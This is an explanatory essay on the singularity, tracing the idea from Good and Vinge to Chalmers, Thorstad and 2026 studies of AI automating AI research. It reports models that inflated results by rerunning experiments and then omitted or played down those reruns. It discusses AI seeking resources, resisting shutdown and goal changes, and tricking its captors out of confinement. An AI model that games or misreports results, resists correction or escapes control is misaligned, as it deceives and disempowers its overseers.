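# The Singularity as Existential Threat and Existential Opportunity: The Case for Transcending Human Limits Through AI or Cognitive Enhancement

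## What the singularity is and the routes to it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which minds of greater than human ability drive change too fast and too deep for ordinary people to follow or steer. Those minds could be machines, people with enhanced brains, or a combination of the two. Writers on the subject commonly claim that such minds could end humanity, but could also free people from long-standing limits such as disease, ageing and the fixed capacity of the human brain. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, whose books include *The Technological Singularity* (2015), calls the singularity both an existential threat and an existential opportunity.

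In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) writes that a singularity could bring a cure for all known diseases, an end to poverty and extraordinary scientific advances. It could also bring the end of the human race, an arms race between warring machines and the power to destroy the planet. Chalmers concludes that even a small chance of a singularity justifies thinking about how to influence it.

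### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The phrase may be Ulam's own, since he puts von Neumann's previous remark in quotation marks but not this one. His account of the conversation does not mention machines smarter than people.

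The British statistician I. J. Good described a possible cause of the singularity in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) supposed that engineers had spent perhaps $100 million building a machine good enough to design a better one. Once they set it to designing its successor, an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Good left open whether this would lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He also expected people to have little time to adjust, because a mechanical brain would probably be of no real use until it neared a critical size, and a great many exceedingly good ones would follow soon after.

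Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, went further, opening with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers quotes the passage but stops just before this proviso, which makes Good sound more optimistic than he was. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes it with the proviso.

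Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the singularity. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the first printed use, from *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Vinge wrote there that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared the resulting transition to the centre of a black hole. He thought the prospect already troubled novelists, because anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough to keep the world intelligible. In a 2001 interview quoted in the same entry, Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. Both expected technology to make the future unknowable, but Vinge expected this because technology would create something smarter than a human being.

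Vinge's 1993 essay, written for a NASA symposium, drew an analogy with evolution. Most animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out possibilities in their heads. Vinge argued that minds able to run such trials at far higher speeds would differ from present humans as much as humans differ from other animals, and would not be humanity's tools.

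The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea and gave it a date. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s and that the singularity would come in 2045, when progress would become too fast for unenhanced minds to follow. He also warned that the biotechnology that would help doctors fight cancer and heart disease could help a terrorist build a lethal virus. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps the date and puts more emphasis on merging with AI. Kurzweil predicts that people will connect their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s and extend their minds many millions of times over by 2045. He expects life to become profoundly better if humanity meets the challenges on the way, but says that "our very survival is in question" if it fails.

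### Three senses of the word

These writers did not all mean the same thing by "the singularity". Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the risks of AI, sorted discussions of it into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Readers usually link these with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively.

Accelerating change is the claim that technological progress speeds up because new technology helps create more technology. In its strong form, the claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves that allow forecasts. Kurzweil's version, the "law of accelerating returns," holds that each advance in computing makes the next one easier to design. By his figure, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote his 2024 book as it had in 2005. This sense of "singularity" does not require a superhuman mind. It also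 does not by itself pick out any special moment, because a quantity that doubles at a steady rate never reaches a point where the pattern breaks. Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth does not imply infinity and says that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor.

The event horizon claim, named after the boundary around a black hole that light cannot escape, is that nobody can predict what happens once minds greater than human ones exist. Taken strictly, this would undercut both the hopes and the fears, since someone who can know nothing about that future has no grounds for expecting either extinction or the end of ageing. Vinge was less strict in practice and used the way humans treat animals to reason about what might follow. Kurzweil is less strict still, noting that physicists have learned a good deal about black holes without entering one. The weaker claim, that we can draw some general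 conclusions about that future but cannot know the details, is easier to defend.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which intelligent systems build more intelligent ones, which then do the same. Chalmers treats this as the core sense of "singularity" and restates Good's reasoning as a formal argument. He distinguishes this sense from a loose one, in which rapid change has unpredictable results, and from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. Known physics gives no reason to expect infinite speed or intelligence, but a loop that stopped at physical limits could still raise intelligence far beyond the human range.

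From here on, unless noted, "singularity" has this third sense, the period of change, with an intelligence explosion as its proposed cause. The choice matters because a development can fit one sense but not another. Vinge thought that without superhuman minds, acceleration would end in a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. Supporters of the idea have also grown wary of the word. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, people have used it inconsistently, and researchers who work on aligning AI with human aims now seldom use it.

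### Four routes to greater-than-human intelligence

Good wrote about machines. Vinge widened the question in 1993 by listing four developments that could produce a superhuman mind:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The interfaces between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
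- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Computers that think for themselves are a form of machine intelligence. Close human-computer interfaces and biological improvement are forms of cognitive enhancement, which means raising people's mental abilities above their present range by biological or technical means. Networks fall partly into both categories, because their users would be part of the resulting mind.

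Vinge drew the boundary differently, grouping networks and interfaces under the name "Intelligence Amplification" (IA) and counting ordinary tools as early steps. In 1993 he wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed chess tournaments with teams of people and computers, and decision-support software that took guidance from its users as well as informing them.

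Machines, networks and interfaces all depend largely on better computer hardware, so if hardware stopped improving, progress on all three would slow and biology would become the main route. A machine could surpass everyone alive, whereas enhancement would give some people superhuman intelligence. This difference between the routes may not last, since enhanced people would presumably be better at building machines too.

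Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) was probably the easier route, because the human brain already solves the hardest design problems. He had hoped it would also be safer, but near the end of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) he admitted that he could not show this. An informal reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans have also evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out more benign than an amplified human one.

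### Superintelligence, existential risk and existential opportunity

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly all fields. A single system that far outperformed the best physicists, surgeons, novelists and generals at their own work would qualify, but a program that can only play chess would not, even if it beat every human player. Chalmers suggests a higher bar, requiring a system to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

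Speed alone may not be enough. Vinge called a human-like mind that runs very fast "weakly superhuman", and contrasted it with "strong superhumanity", which involves a different kind of thought. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The clearest example would be a superintelligent machine that killed everyone while pursuing some aim of its own. Extinction differs in kind from a disaster that some people survive, because it leaves nobody to rebuild and prevents all later generations from existing. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would be the worst event in history, but the survivors could have children and, over centuries, perhaps rebuild what they had lost. Chalmers treats nuclear war as this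 kind of setback, which could delay a singularity by greatly reducing technological capacity.

The definition also covers some futures in which humans survive. If machines took permanent control and kept a small human population with no say in its own affairs, humanity would survive but lose most of its potential. Vinge had something similar in mind when he wrote that physical extinction might not be the most frightening outcome.

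An existential opportunity is a chance to lift limits that have always applied to human life, such as ageing, early death and fixed mental capacity. Halting ageing altogether would be one example. Curing one form of cancer would do great good, but people would still grow old and die at much the same ages. *The Coming Technological Singularity* describes a hope on the larger scale, in which humans become their own successors and live for as long as they can make the universe last.

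### The forecasts and their dates

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this estimate largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and acknowledged that comparing hardware with the brain was uncertain. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants expected hardware as powerful as a brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than scientists generally believed. If so, the computers of the time might have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain, and a singularity might never come.

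| Forecaster | Year | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1958 | A really useful artificial brain | About 13 to 30 years later, if within a century |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI, then a singularity | End of the 2020s, then 2045 |
| Chalmers | 2010 | Human-level AI | More likely than not before 2100 |

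Chalmers doubted that hardware trends were a good guide to when human-level AI would arrive, because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see it before about 2040.

Kurzweil chose 2045 for the singularity because, by his reckoning, the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, finds it unclear why profound disruption would require that much machine intelligence, since the changes he predicts for the early 2030s seem enough to cause it. In 2005 Kurzweil also expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s, when doctors would be able to overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing. That did not happen, and his 2024 book moves the major medical gains to the years ahead.

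As of December 2026, Good's dates have passed, Vinge's window has four years left, and Kurzweil's dates are still to come. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil named the language models GPT-4 and Gemini as the top AI systems at the time of writing. Their successors are far more capable and outperform human specialists at a range of intellectual tasks. None meets Good's definition, which requires a wide lead over people in every intellectual activity. AI systems do part of the work of building better AI systems, but people still direct that work.

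## How intelligence could build greater intelligence

Good argued for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences. Chalmers broke the reasoning into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails:

1. There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon after be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, absent defeaters.
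3. If there is AI above the best human, there will soon after be superintelligence, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters.

In Chalmers' argument, "human-level" means at least as intelligent as an average person, "before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. These timescales make the argument much more cautious than Kurzweil's forecasts. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the machines need not be conscious.

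A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a shortage of energy or a worldwide ban on AI research would all qualify. The argument still makes a substantive claim with this condition, because some ways of avoiding a singularity are not defeaters. For example, if brilliant machines were no better than people at designing machines, the third premise would be false. Chalmers considers a lack of will, or active prevention, the most likely defeater. But when he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to stop such research, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

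### Extendible methods

Chalmers gives two main arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, which engineers will eventually be able to simulate. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a difficulty for the evolutionary argument. Intelligence may have evolved on very few planets, but anyone who asks how hard it was to evolve must live on one of them, so we can infer little about the difficulty from the fact that it evolved here. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role for this reason.

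The second premise requires an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not give parents more intelligent children. Simulating a brain is not obviously extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain is not more intelligent. Machine learning seems extendible, since a team that has trained a human-level system can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers expects one or the other to make the system more intelligent than any human. Enhanced people could also start the process, though he suspects that their biological brains would limit how far it went.

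A critic of this step could claim that human intelligence is close to the highest possible, or that humans can create intelligence up to exactly their own level and no further. Either claim could be true, but it would be a coincidence if evolution had stopped just short of the maximum. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that the second premise only requires extending a method slightly, and that more intelligent systems would then find new methods.

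### The proportionality thesis

For the last step, suppose that the first machine above human level exceeds its makers by some fixed ratio, and that each machine can build a successor that exceeds it by at least the same ratio. After enough steps, this produces a superintelligence. The ratio must not fall below this minimum, because ever-smaller improvements could continue forever without reaching superintelligence.

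The ratio stays fixed if increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis. It needs to hold for only one family of systems, and only over the number of steps required to reach superintelligence.

His evidence for the thesis is thin. He argues that a 10% gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs that produce a gain of more than 10% in the next generation. His example is Alan Turing, whom he considers only somewhat better at design than an average person, but who designed a computer where the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

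Some people doubt that intelligence is a single measurable quantity, so Chalmers restates the argument with two narrower abilities. Gains in the first must lead to further gains, as they would in programming if better programmers could write programs that were even better programmers. The second is an ability people care about, such as doing science, and it must rise along with the first. This version shows that an explosion could be uneven, with programming skill rising sharply while skill at making peace barely improved. Chalmers thinks the first ability is more plausibly linked to scientific ability than to happiness.

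A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied Good's argument by defining a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain would eventually hold the pupils back. Because the parody has the same structure as Good's argument, Good can be right only if designing machines differs from teaching people in these respects.

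### What the numbers imply

Small differences in the returns to intelligence lead to very different futures. If human intelligence is 1 and each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the level passes 100 after 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the level never exceeds about 1.21.

In an intermediate case, the gains shrink more slowly, with each generation's gain equal to 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, and so on). Intelligence then has no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase would take about 60 billion billion generations, so the absence of a ceiling is not enough for an intelligence explosion.

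Chalmers separately describes a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster processors and then run on them. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out this idea in 1985. If each doubling of speed takes two years of work as the designers experience it, the first takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... approaches 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years.

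No physical process could continue this way to the end. If each doubling also brought the 10% gain in intelligence, the 49th generation would have about a tenth of a microsecond to design and build its successor, and no factory could make a chip in that time.

### The growth equation

A simple equation describes growth that never reaches a ceiling, without dividing progress into generations:

dA/dt = cA^b

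A is the level of AI capability, t is time, and c is a positive constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent b measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If b is 0, capability doesn't affect the speed of progress, and A rises in a straight line.

- If b is between 0 and 1, better AI does speed up research, but not enough to keep up the percentage rate of growth. Each doubling takes longer than the one before.
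- If b is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. A constant 10% gain per generation fits this case if generations are equally long.
- If b is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. Growth is then hyperbolic, and the equation gives an infinite value of A at a finite date. The speed explosion is an example with b equal to 2.

The table starts A at 1 and sets c to 0.5 per year.

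| Exponent | Level after 1 year | Level after 1.9 years | Time to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 36 years |
| b = 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 9.2 years |
| b = 2 | 2 | 20 | 1.98 years |

After one year the three curves are hard to tell apart, especially if the measurements are noisy, yet with b equal to 2, A would be infinite a year later. Early data may therefore be a poor guide to the kind of growth under way. The exponent can also change, and a process that starts out hyperbolic can flatten when it runs short of a resource it needs.

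In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but growth then slowed, and demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this case as a warning. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that believers in a singularity must show both that AI is growing at an accelerating rate and that it will keep doing so over many orders of magnitude.

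### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Many earlier sceptics denied that machines could match human intelligence. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that they might come close, and disputes the assumptions about growth instead. He argues that sustained explosive growth is so unusual that claims of it need unusually strong evidence.

The claim Thorstad attacks is in some places stronger than Chalmers's own conclusion. Thorstad points out that most authors have hyperbolic growth in mind. In Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* (2014), for example, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months. After 17.9 months the system is a thousand times as intelligent as at the start, and the curve heads to infinity at month 18. Chalmers's conclusion requires only that superintelligence arrive within decades of AI that surpasses the best human. Ordinary exponential growth would be enough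 for that if it lasted. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would increase a hundredfold in about 13 years and a thousandfold in 20.

**Ideas get harder to find.** Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. Thorstad cites new drug approvals in the United States, which fell from over forty per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became about eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. He adds that the difficulty lies in the problems rather than the researchers, so handing the work to machines would not remove it.

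Chip performance still kept doubling throughout that period because companies invested far more money and labour. Thorstad considers such increases unsustainable, and for human researchers they probably are. In an intelligence explosion, though, each improvement would itself add research labour by making the AI researchers more capable or cheaper to run. Harder problems would then stop the explosion only if their difficulty grew faster than the labour.

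**Bottlenecks.** The slowest part of an algorithm limits how fast the whole can run. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest cannot be sped up, the whole runs only ten times faster. Thorstad argues that the same applies to AI research, where one process that is hard to speed up could delay everything else. The arithmetic is right, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year. How much a bottleneck matters depends on how soon research reaches it.

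**Physical limits.** The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if too much energy flows through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers does not dispute that such limits exist, but he sees little reason to think human brains are near them, and he argues that foreseeable energy supplies should last for many generations of machines. This is a better argument that superintelligence is possible than that it would come quickly, because mines, power stations and factories take years to build.

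**Weak returns to hardware.** Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

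This objection depends on the scale of measurement. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, with each additional 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had noticed that for almost any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. Neither side has a measure that everyone accepts, so the exponent b is hard to determine even in principle. Thorstad fairly asks for a measure of intelligence that does grow exponentially, and for an explanation of why it should track the ability to design AI.

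Thorstad is most persuasive about the Turing example. The example comes from a single moment at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. The gap in design ability between Turing and an average person may have been enormous, in which case the large effect did not come from a small difference.

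Chalmers's earlier reply to McDermott bears on part of this. McDermott had argued in 2012 that ever-smaller improvements would converge on a limit. Chalmers answered that his own argument stipulates a minimum improvement at each step, so McDermott needed to explain why the steps would fall below it. He also argued that designers can jump to a promising and very different design as well as gradually improve the current one. Even if algorithms were already close to their limit, faster machines and more of them might be enough. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, did in five years.

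The Manhattan Project example is a better defence than the Turing one because it does not rely on the proportionality thesis, though it does require a great deal of hardware. Chalmers admitted that he had no conclusive argument for the thesis, and that the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on it. He was disappointed that none of the commentators had examined it.

### Could better software be enough?

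More recent work tries to estimate the returns instead of assuming them. It concentrates on software because improved algorithms can spread to existing chips in days, whereas a chip factory takes years to build. The question is whether AI systems that did all the research could set off an intelligence explosion without new hardware.

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, described this with a number r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. If AI systems do all the research, progress is exponential when r is 1. When r is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, because the extra AI labour more than makes up for the harder problems. In the growth equation, b = 2 − 1/r, so an r of 2 gives a b of 1.5 and an r of 0.5 gives a b of 0. They thought r could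 plausibly exceed 1, based on past progress in software. Their model includes Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find and still allows for an explosion.

The main dispute is over whether the need for experiments would limit growth. Researchers rarely know in advance which ideas will work, so they test them by training models, which takes computing power. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing to test, a million additional AI researchers would mostly be waiting for computing power. Research effort would then accumulate at a constant rate, and growth would be slower than exponential whatever the value of r.

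Believers in a software explosion reply that better researchers would choose better experiments, run them on smaller models and stop failing ones sooner. Better software would also let each chip do more useful work. Sceptics answer that some ideas work on small models but fail on large ones, so the important tests must use models close in size to the best current systems, which keep growing.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on research staff and computing at four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labour could substitute for computing power. With so little data, the answer depended on which version of their model they used. In one version, labour could substitute for computing power, which would allow an intelligence explosion. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour and computing power each needed the other, which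 would hinder an explosion.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, examined a different bottleneck in 2026. He argues that if research needs coding and non-coding work in fixed proportions, speeding up the coding can raise output only by a limited amount. If researchers spent half their time on each, even instant coding could at most double their output, because they could then spend all their time deciding what to try and interpreting the results. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. The limit disappears if AI learns to do the non-coding work too, so its importance depends on how well current systems do that work.

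### The evidence from 2026

METR, a nonprofit, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it took skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. By January 2026, the set was running short of tasks hard enough to test the newest models, according to METR (2026), and METR has since added longer ones.

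On METR's original chart, time horizons doubled every four months, an eightfold increase per year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart in November with longer tasks and some more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they found some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

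METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double appears to be solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which remains untested.

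Nonetheless, b = 1 would produce a steady doubling time, and it could also arise without feedback. AI companies have been spending much more on chips and staff every year, and that alone could keep horizons growing exponentially. To detect a feedback loop, researchers would have to separate AI's contribution to AI research from the effect of higher spending.

The tasks also leave out much of what researchers do. The models learn best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes earlier work in which AI agents scored substantially lower when evaluators judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. Designing tests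 and judging arguments are among the non-coding parts of research in Kwa's model.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could carry out a whole research project. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method of post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training on large amounts of data. Each model had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method that people had recently published, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. Neither model had seen that paper.

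Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, on a generous reading. But it slowed training considerably, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and they acknowledged in their notes that this would inflate the figures. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. This matters as much for a feedback loop as the low scores do, because a system that builds on its own exaggerated results would pass the errors on to its successors. If people have to check everything, that will still limit how fast the systems can improve.

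Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the published method from memory, but it still did not fully match the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and stopped after several failed experiments. Implementing a known idea was evidently hard for these systems, as was coming up with a new one.

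This is good evidence that the models tested could not run a closed loop, in which AI does all the research that leads to better AI. It is weaker evidence about how far away such a loop is, because the test covers only one invention and the comparison favours people. The published method is a success picked from an unknown number of human attempts, most of which presumably failed. A closed loop also doesn't strictly need inventions of this kind, since many small engineering improvements might add up to as much.

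METR looked for such an effect at Anthropic, a leading AI company and the developer of the Claude models, spending over eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on computing, staffing and benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

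This comes closer than the time horizons to measuring the loop itself, because it concerns how much AI is speeding up AI development. But the 80% is a judgment that outsiders cannot check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions extend to the analysis of bottlenecks. He stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and he thinks that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

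The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman thinks such extrapolations confuse improving parts of an AI system under human direction with creating a process that sustains itself. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, compares this with attempts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists have made many of a cell's components but cannot get them to keep one another going. He accepts that AI has made impressive advances in mathematics, but doubts that a system trained to meet goals set by people could produce a change of framework like the one from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's.

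Klainerman is right that no one has demonstrated a self-sustaining loop, but his standard is stricter than an intelligence explosion requires. If people still chose the main directions while AI did nearly everything else, progress could become very fast without being autonomous, although the human share of the work would limit its speed. It is also not clear that the next improvements in AI depend on a new framework rather than better use of the present one.

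A doubling of the pace fits several values of b. It could be a single step up as companies first put capable AI agents to work, or the early part of a hyperbolic curve. If the pace kept rising with each new generation of models while spending on chips and staff grew no faster than before, that would suggest a hyperbolic curve. METR's assessment covers only one company and about a year of faster progress, which is too little to tell which explanation is right.

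## How a singularity could destroy or displace humanity

An intelligence explosion could harm humanity through what very capable AI systems do or what people do with them. The best-known argument concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that differ from those its makers or users intended. Even if the systems obeyed every instruction, humanity could lose control of its future if a few people used them to take power or if institutions gradually stopped needing most people. Rivalry between developers makes all these outcomes harder to prevent.

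### The argument from misalignment

1. An AI system gains abilities well beyond those of its makers, including planning, persuasion and research.
2. Its aims differ from the ones its makers intended.
3. Resources and freedom from interference help with almost any aim, so the system acquires resources and keeps people from stopping it.
4. Once it has succeeded, people cannot correct the mistake.

A feedback loop in AI research would be one way to reach the first step, but slower progress could get there too.

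The second step rests on how developers make modern systems. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well in training, rather than specifying its aims directly, and many different aims could produce the same score. For example, a system trained on people's ratings of its answers may come to aim at accuracy or at looking accurate to the raters. Nobody can tell these two aims apart while the raters can check the answers, but the aims lead to different answers once the work becomes too hard to check.

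The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the reasoning behind the third step in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom later named it instrumental convergence. A system that aims to prove as many theorems as possible could prove more with more computers, and none after someone switched it off. It would therefore have reason to acquire computers and avoid being switched off, even if it didn't fear death or dislike people. It would also have reason to stop its developers from changing its aim, since a system with a different aim would prove fewer theorems.

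This reasoning applies to some aims more than others. A system whose only aim is to answer one question within ten minutes, on the computer it already has, gains little from seizing more computers. Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued in 2022 that useful systems might pursue goals too weakly for the third step to follow. That is possible, but customers pay for systems that finish long, difficult jobs, so companies have a reason to train for persistence.

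Vinge considered a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler to confine superhuman machines and examine their results before using them. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about 32 seconds of the captors' time, and Vinge expected the prisoner to come up with "helpful advice" that would lead to freedom. Captors who accepted only answers they could check, such as mathematical proofs, would be much harder to trick, but they would also get much less use out of the prisoner.

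One of the main disputes is whether people could recover from a failure. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. They found that speakers who disagreed about existential risk mostly differed over causes and forecasts. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast capability will grow and whether failures are recoverable.

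LeCun expects defences to keep up. He thinks personal AI assistants will block manipulative messages as spam filters do, and new techniques will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more. At most, this proves that nobody can guarantee safety, which is also true of aircraft and doesn't establish how large the risk is. LeCun's comparison is weak because a spam filter can miss one message in a hundred and still be useful, since one message rarely does lasting damage, whereas a system that permanently removed human control would need to succeed only once.

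### Whether intelligence brings better values

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. For example, a programmer can make a chess engine look for the worst move instead of the best by reversing the sign of its score, without weakening its search. The thesis is Bostrom's answer to a natural objection to the second step, that a mind able to outwit all of humanity would also see that killing everyone for the sake of theorems is wrong, or at least pointless.

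The disagreement is much older than AI. David Hume held that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not to decide what to want. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral. Chalmers notes that if Kant was right and intelligence goes with rationality, an intelligence explosion should also bring a "morality explosion". We can't count on that if Hume was right.

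The argument that superintelligence could cause human extinction depends heavily on the definition of intelligence. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligent behaviour as complex behaviour that helps a system reach its goals. The orthogonality thesis is very plausible on this definition, because skill at reaching goals does not determine which goals to have. In a 2022 paper with Michael Cannon, however, Müller argued that the case for extinction uses "intelligence" in two senses. Superintelligence is expected on the basis of human-like general intelligence, which includes the ability to question one's own goals, while the orthogonality thesis concerns only skill at finding means to an end.

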